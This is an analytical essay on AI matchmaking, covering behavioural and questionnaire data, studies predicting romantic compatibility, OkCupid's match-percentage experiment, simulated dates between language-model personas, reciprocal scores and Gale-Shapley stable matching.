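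Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, as a Dutch case shows. In 2023 Breeze, a dating app that sends people who like each other straight to a date, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about its algorithm, which used profile texts and likes but not photographs or ethnicity. Such a model can still learn that users with a certain pattern of likes rarely receive likes from the majority. The Institute concluded that the algorithm indirectly disadvantaged non-white users and that Breeze had to prevent this. In *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) note that the Institute relied on Breeze's assumptions about its mostly white users' preferences and that neither party cited research to support them, so the decision is a better guide to a company's duties than to the size of the effect.

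### An impulsive and a reflective self

Even a platform designed only to make its users happy could misjudge what they want by relying on their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

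The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks through a series of items, which on a dating app would be profiles. With probability p, a profile appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self gets an average value v from each profile while its interest lasts, and after each profile its interest continues with probability q. Looking at a profile also uses time that would be worth W elsewhere.

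A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) profiles, and each is worth v − W. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user swiping for an average of p/(1 − p) more profiles, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives

profiles viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

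Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5 on Carla's current feed. She views 10 + 1 = 11 profiles in an average session, and the net value to her is 5 − 1 = 4. The company tests two new feeds. Feed A has fuller profiles of men who want what she wants, so her interest lasts longer and q rises to 0.923. Feed B has more striking photographs, which raise p to 0.8 and change nothing else.

| | Current feed | Feed A | Feed B |
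|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that reflective interest continues (q) | 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.9 |
| Chance of an impulsive next swipe (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Profiles viewed per session | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Net value to Carla | 4 | 5.5 | 1 |

Both feeds increase use by 27%, so a test that measures only use would show no difference between them. But Feed A makes Carla better off, while Feed B cuts what she gains from the app by three quarters. If the company makes Feed B harder to stop using, her sessions will lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, where she views 15 profiles and gains nothing. If p rises any further, she quits, and the company loses its most engaged user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey".

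The model leaves out much of what matters in dating. It gives every profile the same expected value, although most of an app's benefit may come from a single introduction, and it ignores the person on the other side. It also assumes the reflective self is right, which some people would dispute when it comes to attraction. Still, the problem it describes applies to likes. If Carla's impulsive self does most of the swiping, a system trained on her swipes learns what appeals to that self. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data could help a platform tell the two situations apart. For example, a dating app could ask Carla a week later which matches she was glad to have made.

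### The case for behavioural data

Despite these problems, a platform would be unwise to ignore behaviour, partly because there is so much of it. Pronk and Denissen cite a figure of 140 potential partners a day for the average active Tinder user. That comes to more than 4,000 decisions a month, which is more answers than a platform could get from a questionnaire.

Behaviour is also harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. A man can claim to want marriage in one sentence, but he would have to keep up a false pattern over hundreds of swipes, which would worsen his recommendations. This argument is strongest when a like has consequences. On Breeze, users pay for each match and cannot freely back out of dates, so they have reason to like only people they want to meet.

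Finally, behaviour can correct what people misreport about themselves, such as how much looks matter to them, and show preferences they do not mention. Cassidy, Rosenberger and a colleague compared the written profiles of 1,168 men in Los Angeles and Sydney on Jack'd, a gay dating app, with a record of the men's behaviour on the app. Few profiles expressed a racial preference, but the behaviour showed clear ones. Whether a platform should act on these preferences is a separate question, since some of the men might not have endorsed the pattern if they had seen it.

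### From swipes to relationships

The best test of a like is whether it leads to a relationship, but researchers can rarely follow people that far. Berkeren Büyükeren, Alexey Makarin and Heyu Xiong instead studied the introduction of swiping, using Tinder's early marketing to US fraternities and sororities as a natural experiment. Sexual activity among students rose substantially when dating apps arrived, but committed relationships did not, according to Global Dating Insights' *Study Links Early Dating Apps to Rise in Campus Hookups, Not Dates*. The study measured the effect of the early apps as a whole, so it cannot show which likes led to relationships.

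Dates are a closer measure of long-term relationship outcomes than likes, but a system that learned to maximise first dates might more often recommend people with higher scores for narcissism and psychopathy. *Psychopathic men and less selective women report more sex via Tinder* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which such people were more likely to report finding dates and sexual partners through dating apps.

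Otani's study of IBJ follows people much further, from the first application to an accepted marriage proposal. It uses the change in a member's displayed age on their birthday, when nothing else on the profile changes automatically. The number of applications often rose slightly after a birthday. But for women, applications received after the birthday led to fewer engagements at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, with a fall of about 22% at 35.

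Most of the loss came early. Applications shifted from younger to older men, and the number of meetings per application fell by about 17%. Couples who met were about as likely as before to continue. Because IBJ lets members sort profiles by age, Otani cannot tell whether men reacted to the number itself or saw different profiles. IBJ's members are also more committed to marriage than most app users. But even in this group, a recommender that measured success by applications would have recorded the birthday as a small improvement for many of the women whose chances of an engagement had fallen.

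## Predicting whether two particular people will suit each other

A system that predicts likes well may have learned only which users are popular and which ones like almost everyone. But a user needs an AI matchmaker that can tell who would suit them in particular, including people who are not especially popular.

### Splitting liking into its parts

Psychologists separate general appeal from compatibility with the social relations model, which treats one person's liking for another as a sum:

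liking of i for j = m + aᵢ + pⱼ + rᵢⱼ + error

Here m is the average rating in the whole group. The actor effect, aᵢ, is i's general tendency to like people, and the partner effect, pⱼ, is j's general popularity. The relationship effect, rᵢⱼ, is the liking specific to this pair, or their compatibility. The error covers accidents such as a careless answer.

Suppose the average rating at a speed-dating event is 5 out of 9. Carla gives her dates an average of 4, so her actor effect is −1. Paul gets an average of 4, so his partner effect is also −1. Based on these two effects, we would expect Carla to give Paul 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. If she gives him a 7, the other 4 points are specific to the pair (the relationship effect), apart from any error. Paul's liking for Carla has its own relationship effect, which could be zero or negative.

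An invented example shows how well a system can predict likes from popularity and choosiness alone. Half the women on an app are keen and half are choosy, while half the men are popular and half are not. Keen women like popular men 80% of the time and other men 30% of the time. For choosy women, the figures are 20% and 2%. No woman in this example has any individual taste, yet a model using only these four rates has an AUC of 0.84. CoupLink's AUC of 0.906 for men's likes therefore does not show how well its system can predict which woman suits which man.

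The actor effect does not help a service choose whom to show Carla, because it changes her predicted liking for every man by the same amount. The service has to use popularity and compatibility instead, and if it can predict only popularity, it will give every woman the same list.

### What a questionnaire can predict

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether machine learning could predict each part of liking from information collected before people met. They used the seven Northwestern speed-dating events of 2005, with 163 students, and eight more from 2007, with 187. One to two weeks before each event, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, well-being, attractiveness, approach to relationships and what they wanted in a partner. This produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second.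 After each four-minute date, the students rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes.

The researchers used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of questions. It might first ask whether the man is extraverted and then, only if he is, whether the woman has low self-esteem. It predicts the average liking in the group where each case ends up. Because later questions can depend on earlier answers, trees can discover combinations of traits that no psychologist has proposed. A single tree also picks up accidents in the data, so the researchers built 5,000 trees from random parts of it and tested each one on cases it had not used. They measured success as

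variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the real scores).

A score of 1 would be perfect. A score below zero means that the forest did worse than guessing the average every time.

The researchers also trained models on the first group and used them to predict the second group's ratings. The last column of this table shows how those predictions correlated with the actual ratings.

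| Part of liking | Share of all variation in ratings | Variance explained by questionnaires | Correlation in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to like others | 12–14% | 4–18% | 0.19 |
| Popularity | 23–26% | 7–27% | 0.26 |
| Specific to the pair | 31–36% | None | −0.06 for men, 0.02 for women |

The rest of the variation, about 30%, was error. The questionnaires could partly predict popularity because students who considered themselves attractive were more popular with their dates. But the questionnaires did not help predict compatibility, the largest of the three parts, where most of the random forests scored below zero and the best explained 1.3% of the variation.

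To check whether random forests were bad at finding compatibility, the researchers created artificial data in which particular traits suited particular preferences, and the forests found the pattern. They also gave the forests the students' impressions from just after each date, which explained 16–29% of pair-specific liking. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. Students rated chemistry in the same short questionnaire as their liking, so the result doesn't show that liking can be forecast, but it does show that pair-specific liking is more than noise.

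The students were also very similar. Almost all were about 20, and they attended the same university. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel point out that people in a more varied group might sort themselves by age, education or religion, which would make some compatibility predictable. Dating services already let users filter on most of these things, so a system that finds such patterns may add little to a good set of filters.

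Sample size is a more serious limitation. Each analysis of compatibility used about 1,000 pairs. If compatibility comes from many combinations of traits, each with a tiny effect, researchers might need many thousands of participants to find them, as geneticists do to study the effects of single genes. A large platform has that many users. The study is therefore strong evidence that a questionnaire can't reliably predict chemistry between strangers like its participants, but weaker evidence against small effects that only a platform could detect.

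### From a speed-date to a relationship

A four-minute impression matters little to someone who wants a lasting relationship if it fades by the next day. In *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022) followed 559 people after more than 6,600 speed-dates. The participants came from the two Northwestern studies, with an extra event for 12 men who date men, and from a comic-book convention in Toronto. Those who matched (both people said yes) answered repeated surveys over one to four months.

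Both popularity and compatibility (pair-specific liking) predicted later romantic interest and whether people met again or kept in touch. The results are given as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that a higher rating on the night went with better odds of the outcome. For later romantic interest, the odds ratio was 2.45 for the other person's popularity and 1.75 for pair-specific liking. For meeting again or keeping in touch, pair-specific liking was the stronger predictor, at 1.43 compared with 1.15 for popularity. The odds were also better if the other person had felt a particular liking in return, with an odds ratio of 1.47.

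These effects are modest. Across all outcomes, the average correlation was 0.22 for popularity and 0.15 for compatibility, and the follow-up left out every pair in which one person had said no. Still, two people can learn something useful about each other in four minutes that half an hour of questions beforehand did not reveal. Baxter and colleagues also cite research suggesting that popularity, the part of attraction that questionnaires predict best, matters less as people get to know each other, while compatibility matters more.

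Many couples begin as friends or acquaintances and may take months to decide how they feel. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2022) studied this period among 208 single first-year students at an American university. The students first completed 159 measures of themselves. Every three weeks from October to April, they named the two people they most wanted a relationship with and reported again on everyone they had named before. By the end they had named 1,065 potential partners and dated 112 of them.

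The students' answers about themselves explained about 11% of the variation in their interest when they first named someone. Their views of that person, such as how attractive or exciting they found them, explained about 36%. Combining the two sets of answers explained only about three percentage points more than the views of the person alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. If certain kinds of people were especially drawn to certain kinds of partners, the combination should have helped more.

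None of the models predicted students' interest well. Three weeks after a student first named someone, interest had typically fallen by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. No model explained more than 10% of the variation in interest at a student's last report on someone, or more than 2.4% of the variation in how interest changed over time. But the potential partners did not answer any questions, so the study could not test a system that compares two people's answers.

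Popularity also seems to matter less among acquaintances than at a speed-dating event. In a University of California article about this research, Karen Michele Nikos-Rose quotes Eastwick as saying that outside observers' ratings of attractiveness did not predict which potential partners the students desired most. This may be partly because the students named only people who already interested them, but it suggests that general attractiveness is a poor guide to whom someone will want after getting to know them.

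### Couples who are already together

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of established couples. It combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, which had followed a total of 11,196 couples for an average of 14 months. The team again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied people were with their relationships.

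The best predictors were people's views of the relationship, such as whether they thought their partner was committed, how much they appreciated their partner, and how satisfied they were with their sex life. Among people's answers about themselves, the best predictors were general satisfaction with life, negative moods, depression, and anxiety about or avoidance of closeness.

The table compares the two kinds of answer across the three machine-learning studies. The first row gives shares of pair-specific liking only, and the other rows give shares of all the variation in the outcome.

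| Outcome | Explained by answers about oneself | Explained by views of the other person or the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-specific liking after a speed-date | None | 16–29% |
| Romantic interest on first naming someone | About 11% | About 36% |
| Couples' satisfaction at the start | 21% | 45% |
| Couples' satisfaction at the end | 12% | 18% |
| Change in couples' satisfaction | 5% at most | 5% at most |

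Before a first meeting, a matchmaker has only people's answers about themselves. Such answers accounted for 21% of the variation in satisfaction among couples, but the couples were already together when they gave them, so the figure may overstate what a questionnaire could predict before two people meet. For example, an unhappy relationship may make someone depressed, and a questionnaire completed before the couple met would not have picked that up.

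Most of the 21% comes from a person's own traits, which explained 19% of satisfaction by themselves. The partner's traits alone explained 5%, and using both sets together raised the total only to 21%, although the forests could have detected any strong tendency for certain traits to go well together. A matchmaker could use such a result to predict that Carla will be fairly content with most partners, or that a man with frequent low moods will be less content than average with anyone, but it would not help much in deciding whether to introduce them to each other. Because the data cover only existing couples, they also leave out badly suited pairs who never got together.

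### When a compatibility score changes behaviour

Another problem is that showing users a compatibility score can influence the behaviour the service later uses to check that score. OkCupid, a dating site that shows users a "match percentage" for each other, tested this by giving some of them false percentages. Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, describes the experiment in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014).

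The match percentage seemed to work, since higher percentages went with longer conversations and more exchanges of contact details. OkCupid tested whether people were simply believing the number by telling pairs with a true match of 30% that it was 90%. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation. In a second test, the company told good matches that they were bad ones. Conversations were most likely when a pair was a good match and was told so, which suggests that the true percentage had some value. But Rudder concluded that, taken separately, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

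Exchanging four messages is weak evidence that two people like each other. Someone who trusts the site might keep a dull conversation going because the score is high, then lose interest on the first date. The experiment does show that a company cannot validate a score by counting conversations among users who have seen it. The same applies to the written explanations that Known sends with its introductions. A fair test would hide the score, or give both well-matched and poorly matched pairs the same neutral introduction.

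Hiding the score would also avoid deceiving people. OkCupid told users the correct percentages after the experiment, but some good matches may already have passed each other over. Rudder published the results soon after Facebook was heavily criticized for a psychological study of its own users. Fortune's *OkCupid* (2014) reports that he defended such experiments as a normal part of how websites work.

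Photographs can also affect what people do on a site without predicting how a date will go. For seven hours in January 2013, OkCupid removed all pictures to promote a blind-date app. People answered first messages 44% more often than usual, according to The Week's *OkCupid*. When the pictures came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photos, which Rudder writes "melted away". Women who used the blind-date app enjoyed their dates about equally, however good-looking the man was, even though they judged men online by their looks as much as other users did. People who try a blind-date app may care less than most about looks in person, but the result is another reason to be cautious about using predicted likes to predict how two people will get on.

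### Simulated dates between AI personas

Some developers hope to get around the limits of questionnaires by simulating the meeting. Ditto, the student service, simulates 1,000 dates before proposing one. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) describes a similar method in detail and tests it on real data.

The data are records of 8,378 four-minute speed-dates among 552 people, collected between 2002 and 2004. A language model first turns each person's age, interests, self-ratings and preferences into a 300–500-word description, called a persona. A second model then plays both people, writing a private thought and a public reply at each turn. Only the reply goes to the other persona. Afterwards the model can rate the date from each side, and a separate "love observer" rates the pair's compatibility from 0 to 10 after reading the personas and the conversation. The observer can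 also see ten example pairs, five that matched and five that did not.

Using only what was known before the dates, the observer predicted mutual matches with an AUC of 0.60. Logistic regression reached 0.61 on the same data. A method that only measured how similar the two people were scored 0.54, and guessing would score 0.50. The observer's F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.66 for logistic regression. The simulated conversations therefore added almost nothing to what logistic regression could predict with much less computation.

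Even the 0.60 may not reflect compatibility. The researchers predicted whether two people matched, and popular people match more often with everyone. Because they did not separate the pair's compatibility from each person's general popularity, the observer may have learned only which personas sounded appealing.

A simulation also starts with the same information as logistic regression. If Paul's profile doesn't mention that he laughs easily when he is nervous, his persona won't laugh that way unless the model invents the trait. A language model can add general knowledge about people, such as how someone who loves hiking might talk to someone who hates the outdoors. This could be useful, and models much stronger than the small ones in this experiment are now available. But a better model cannot recover a fact about Paul that is neither in his data nor predictable from it. A long interview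 or a record of his real conversations would give the simulation more information about him.

### What the divorce data measured

Shang and colleagues ran a second test that seems more relevant to lasting relationships. They created personas for a husband and a wife and put them through three crises, such as a job offer 2,000 miles away. One model described the circumstances while the personas responded, and an observer then rated how likely the couple was to divorce. These ratings reached an AUC of 0.92, while logistic regression reached a perfect 1.00.

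These results are so high because of how the data were collected. *Divorce Prediction Using Correlation Based Feature Selection and Artificial Neural Networks* (Yöntem, Adem and colleagues, 2019) used questionnaire answers from 84 divorced and 86 married people in Turkey. The divorced participants answered by thinking back to their marriages. The study included married people only if they were happy and had no thought of divorce. It left out everyone in between, including unhappy couples who stay together and contented couples who later split up.

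The questions were also about the marriage itself. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Divorce Predictors data set* (2019) lists all 54 statements, including "We are like two strangers who share the same environment at home". Others are about enjoying holidays with the spouse, knowing the spouse's favourite food, or insulting the spouse during arguments. Nobody could answer these before a first date. How the marriage ended may also affect how a divorced person remembers it. Yöntem and colleagues could tell the two groups apart with 98.8% accuracy using only six of the statements.

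The data therefore show that divorced people describe their past marriages very differently from how happily married people describe their current ones, but not that anyone can predict a divorce, least of all between two people who haven't met. Shang and colleagues call the participants 170 couples, but the original study reports 84 men and 86 women, so apparently only one person from each marriage took part. If so, both the husband's and the wife's personas came from one spouse's answers.

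It is also unclear what the simulated crises contributed, because the observer saw the original questionnaire answers along with the personas' reactions and could compare them with ten examples whose outcomes were known. Shang and colleagues do not report how well it would have done with the answers alone.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The researchers also present a theorem that predictions from simulated dates become correct as the language model gets better at imitating people. In simplified notation, it bounds the error in the predicted compatibility of i and j:

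|predicted − true| ≤ L₁ε + L₂δ

Here ε is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the simulated person's probability of taking an action and the real person's. δ measures how unpredictable people are at critical moments in a relationship, and L₁ and L₂ are constants. If ε and δ both shrink to zero, the error does too.

The theorem assumes that the model copies each person's reactions almost perfectly, and that the person reacts in nearly the same way every time the same kind of crisis occurs. It also assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out and that everyday life contributes almost nothing. Shang and colleagues support these assumptions with research on conflict and personality, but their experiments do not test them directly.

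The proof also assumes that true compatibility is the rating the observer would give after watching the real relationship. If the observer overvalued polite conversation, its ratings would have that bias even if the simulation were perfect.

The second half of the theorem is about whole groups of people. As the errors vanish, pairing people by their predicted scores is supposed to give the one stable matching, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with their partners. There is only one such matching if both members of every pair value the relationship equally and no two pairs have the same score. But if their values differ, as when Idris enjoys an affair that Carla regrets, there can be several stable matchings, and the theorem doesn't determine which one people should get.

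The theorem shows that near-perfect copies of two predictable people would be useful for matchmaking, but it gives no reason to think that a profile or an interview contains enough information to make such copies.

### What would overturn the pessimistic finding

Richer data might predict compatibility where questionnaires failed, but the tests so far have mostly measured other things. PsyPost's *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* describes an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of people they found attractive and then received fake feedback about whether each person liked them back. Machine-learning models used recordings of brain activity to predict participants' reactions better than chance, and were more accurate for rejection than for acceptance. The experiment tested whether models can detect what someone feels while looking at a screen,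 not whether they can predict how well that person would get on with someone they have not met.

Researchers would need to test richer data in the same way as an AI interview, by introducing users at random, so that some meet people with low predicted scores, and not telling them the predictions. They would then subtract each person's general tendency to like others and each person's popularity, and check whether the predictions still correlated with the liking that remained. They would have to use people whose data had not helped to train the system, and show that it did better than ordinary filters on age, religion and similar facts.

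The correlation would not have to be large to be useful, because a service can choose from many candidates. If pair-specific liking follows a bell curve, the best of 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A service with imperfect predictions gets only part of that benefit:

expected gain = correlation × 2.5 × standard deviation of pair-specific liking.

In the first speed-dating sample, the standard deviation of compatibility was about 1.2 points on the nine-point scale. A correlation of 0.2 would give Carla a man she liked about 0.6 points more than his popularity would suggest, even though the system explained only 4% of the variation in compatibility. With the correlation of 0.02 that the researchers found for women, the gain would be 0.06 points, too small for her to notice. The 95% confidence interval for that result ran from −0.04 to 0.08, so a correlation of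 0.2 is unlikely for that questionnaire and that kind of student, though it remains possible with other data. The gain would be smaller if the system also had to find a man who particularly liked Carla.

Success on first dates would not show whether a system could predict long-term outcomes. A system might be unable to predict chemistry but good at recognising couples who would do well if they got together, for instance because they want the same kind of life. Testing this is much harder. At a speed-dating event, researchers need each person to rate about a dozen others to separate compatibility from general tendencies. For lasting relationships, they would need people who had been in several, ideally with partners who had also been in several, and information about all of them from before each couple met. No laboratory study has come close to collecting such data, but a platform that kept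 in touch with its users for many years might.

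## Turning two people's preferences into a match

Once a service has predicted how much Carla would like each man and how much each man would like her, it still has to decide whom to introduce. It can combine the two predictions for each pair into a single number and show her the men with the highest numbers. Or it can consider everyone's preferences at once and look for a set of pairs in which no two people would both leave their partners for each other.

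### One score from two predictions

Researchers call the combined number a reciprocal score. Suppose a service predicts Carla's interest in Idris at 0.9 and his interest in her at 0.3, while she and Ben are each at 0.5. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | Formula for x and y | Carla and Idris (0.9, 0.3) | Carla and Ben (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean | 2xy / (x + y) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
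| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The product ranks Idris first, while the harmonic mean and the minimum rank Ben first. If the figures are the chances of a like and of a returned like, the product is the chance of a mutual like, as on CoupLink. In that case, a service trying to maximise mutual likes should show her Idris. The harmonic mean and the minimum penalise one-sided interest more heavily, which could make sense if the figures measure how strongly each person feels, but neither gives the probability of an event.

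Pizzato and colleagues' *RECON* (2010), an early reciprocal recommender for dating, used the harmonic mean of the two people's preference scores. Taking both people's interest into account substantially improved its predictions on data from a large Australian dating site. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) also uses the harmonic mean, while *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) treats multiplying the two scores as a conventional method to improve on. In *Optimally Balancing Receiver and Recommended Users' Importance in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for the best weight to give each person's interest.

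Tomita (2026) writes in *MODE* that services widely use such scores because they are simple, but that the scores have no theoretical foundation and their performance depends on the scale of the predictions. In the example, if the model's figures for men's interest were twice as high, Idris would be at 0.6 and Ben at 1.0. Their harmonic means would then be 0.72 and 0.67, so Idris would overtake Ben, as he would under the minimum. The product would keep the same order, because doubling every man's figure doubles every product. A service that uses the harmonic mean therefore needs predictions that mean the same thing for both sexes, which is harder to achieve if one sex gives likes much more freely.

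None of these scores takes competition into account. If Ben has the highest score for Carla and for fifty other women, the service will recommend him to all of them.

### Deferred acceptance step by step

The best-known way to deal with competition is a procedure now called deferred acceptance, from Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). It pairs equal numbers of men and women so that no man and woman prefer each other to their partners. Two people who do prefer each other are a blocking pair, and a matching without any is stable. Gale and Shapley used the procedure to prove that a stable matching always exists.

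In their description the men propose, but the procedure works equally well if the women do. Suppose three women and three men rank each other as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Idris | Ben | Paul |
| Dana | Ben | Paul | Idris |
| Ema | Idris | Paul | Ben |
| Idris | Ema | Carla | Dana |
| Ben | Carla | Dana | Ema |
| Paul | Carla | Ema | Dana |

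In the first round, each woman proposes to her favourite. Carla and Ema both choose Idris, and Dana chooses Ben. Idris provisionally accepts Ema and rejects Carla, while Ben provisionally accepts Dana. In the second round, Carla proposes to Ben, who prefers her and drops Dana. In the third, Dana proposes to Paul, who has no other offer and accepts. Every woman now has a partner, so the provisional acceptances become final, matching Carla with Ben, Dana with Paul, and Ema with Idris.

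The procedure ends because no woman proposes to the same man twice. With n people on each side, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, or five in this example. If everyone prefers any partner to none, everyone also ends up with a partner. Once a man receives a proposal, he always holds one. Every man could therefore reject a woman only if the n men held proposals from n other women, but there are only n − 1 other women.

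Carla's case shows why the result is stable. She would rather be with Idris than with Ben, but she has already proposed to Idris, and he rejected her for Ema. A man gives up a proposal only for one he likes better, so Idris prefers his final partner to Carla. The same argument applies to any man a woman prefers to her partner, so there can't be a blocking pair.

Deferred acceptance also works when the two sides are unequal in number, although some people then stay single. If people rank only those they would accept, it never pairs them with someone they like less than being single.

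### The side that proposes does better

There can be several stable matchings, and some are better for one side than the other. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men each have a different favourite, and each woman ranks last the man who likes her most. If the men propose, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last. If the women propose, it is the other way round. Giving everyone their second choice is also stable, and many people would find it fairer, but deferred acceptance doesn't produce that matching, whichever side proposes.

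Gale and Shapley proved that the side that proposes always gets its best stable outcome. If women propose, each woman does at least as well as in any other stable matching. To see why, call a man "possible" for a woman if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose that a possible man rejects a woman during the procedure, and that the first time this happens is when Idris rejects Carla for Ema. Every man Ema prefers to Idris has already rejected her, and because this is the first rejection by a possible man, none of those men was possible for her. In a stable matching that paired Carla with Idris, Ema would therefore have a man she likes less than Idris. But Idris also prefers Ema to Carla, so he and Ema would be a blocking pair, and the matching would not be stable.

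The same matching is the worst stable one for the side that receives proposals. A dating service that uses deferred acceptance therefore has to decide whose preferences to favour. On a service such as CoupLink, where men usually send the first like, following that custom in the algorithm would favour men.

### When honesty pays

A matching rule needs accurate preferences, but people might misreport theirs to get a better partner. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012), in its background paper for Shapley and Alvin Roth's economics prize, explains that stability encourages people to join a market voluntarily, while good incentives discourage them from manipulating it. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, worked out how far a rule can provide both stability and good incentives.

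Roth proved that the people who propose can never get a better match by lying about their preferences. Part of the reason is that Carla loses nothing by asking Idris first, because she can still ask Ben if Idris rejects her. Roth also proved that a false list can't help her indirectly by changing whom the other women propose to. He showed that if a lie could get Carla a certain man, she could get the same man by putting him first on her list. He also showed that falsely putting a man first can't make any other woman worse off unless it makes Carla worse off.

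In the example, suppose Carla puts a different man first and does at least as well as with Ben. The other women then do at least as well as before, so Ema still has Idris, her first choice. Somebody has to end up with Paul. It can't be Carla, who likes him less than Ben, so it must be Dana. But Dana prefers Ben to Paul and proposed to Ben first, so he must have rejected her for someone he likes better. Carla is the only woman he ranks above Dana, so Carla ends up with Ben again and has gained nothing. Roth's general proof works backwards from the last proposal in much the same way.

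The people who receive proposals have no such guarantee, and Roth proved that no stable rule can give it to everyone. His proof uses three people on each side, but two are enough if people can refuse a partner. Suppose Carla prefers Idris to Ben and Dana prefers Ben to Idris, while this time Idris prefers Dana and Ben prefers Carla. There are two stable matchings, one that gives both women their favourite and one that gives both men theirs. A stable rule must produce one of them, and either way someone can gain by lying. If the women get their favourites, Ben can claim that he would rather be single than be with Dana, and the only stable matching is then the one that gives him Carla. If the men get their favourites, Carla can get Idris by making the same claim about Ben.

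A rule can be strategy-proof if it doesn't have to produce stable matches. In Roth's example, one man picks any woman he likes, the next picks from those who remain, and so on. No one can gain by lying, but only because the women's preferences have no effect.

On most apps, users don't submit a ranked list, so misreporting would mean skipping someone they would accept. To gain from this, a user would need to know a lot about what everyone else wants. Ordinary users don't know that, although an AI agent that represents many people might. People who are honest but mistaken about whom they will be happy with are probably a bigger problem for a matchmaker.

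### A stable match based on the wrong rankings

Suppose two women, A1 and A2, and two men, B1 and B2, join a service that ranks potential partners by predicted likes. Their later happiness would give different rankings:

| Person | First choice by likes | First choice by later happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | B2 |
| A2 | B1 | B1 |
| B1 | A1 | A2 |
| B2 | A1 | A1 |

Based on the likes, both women propose to B1. He keeps A1 and rejects A2, who then proposes to B2. The resulting matches, A1–B1 and A2–B2, are stable because A1 and B1 are each other's first choice.

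The procedure worked correctly but produced the worst possible matching by later happiness, with everyone getting their last choice. A1 and B2 would both be happier with each other, and so would A2 and B1, so both of those pairs block the matching.

A2 and B2 each preferred the person who would make them happiest, but A1 and B1, the two most popular people, did not. Those two mistakes give all four people the wrong partner. If the service corrected either one, deferred acceptance would choose A1–B2 and A2–B1, which is best for everyone.

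The service might never discover the problem, because A1 and B1 liked each other and it recorded a successful introduction. By the time they are unhappy, A1 may still never have met B2, and two people who have not met cannot leave their partners for each other. A matching can therefore last in practice even though it has blocking pairs.

A stable match is therefore only as good as the rankings a service supplies. Sekiya and colleagues found a milder case of this when they simulated deferred acceptance using CoupLink data. Ranking pairs by the predicted chance of a mutual like, including whether both people would log in, worked significantly better than ranking them only by the chance of the first like. The better ranking still measured early interest rather than later happiness.

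Even correct rankings don't show how much better one partner is than another. Suppose A1 and B1 would each have a happiness of 6 out of 10 together, and A2 and B2 would each have only 1. In either of the other two possible pairs, each person would have 5. The stable matching is A1–B1 and A2–B2, with a total happiness of 14, while the alternative has a total of 20. Some people would consider the alternative better, but it requires A1 and B1 to each give up 1 point so that A2 and B2 can each gain 4. Deferred acceptance never requires such a sacrifice, and a dating service has no obvious right to impose one.

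### How close a real dating site came to a stable matching

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, tested whether people who search for themselves end up with roughly the partners that deferred acceptance would assign them. They studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego who used a dating site over three and a half months in 2003. They left out people looking for a casual relationship.

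The researchers estimated users' preferences from their first emails. If a man opened two profiles and wrote to only one of the women, the researchers assumed he preferred her. They used these choices to estimate how much men and women cared about age, looks, income and other traits, including similarity to themselves. The model also included a random term for each pair to account for preferences that the recorded traits did not explain.

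Hitsch and colleagues then used these preferences to rank everyone and ran deferred acceptance 100 times with different random terms. They compared the results with actual matches on the site, counting a match when both people shared contact details or used a phrase such as "let's meet". Only 4.3% of men's first emails led to a match.

The table gives the correlation between partners' traits in each kind of match. A correlation of zero would mean that people with more of a trait were no more likely than others to have a partner with more of it.

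| Trait | Actual matches on the site | Matches from deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Body mass index | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The patterns are fairly similar, except for looks, and the researchers point out that many users had no photograph. The correlations were almost the same whether men or women proposed. This is reassuring for a service that has to choose which side proposes, although two matchings with the same correlations can still give many people different partners.

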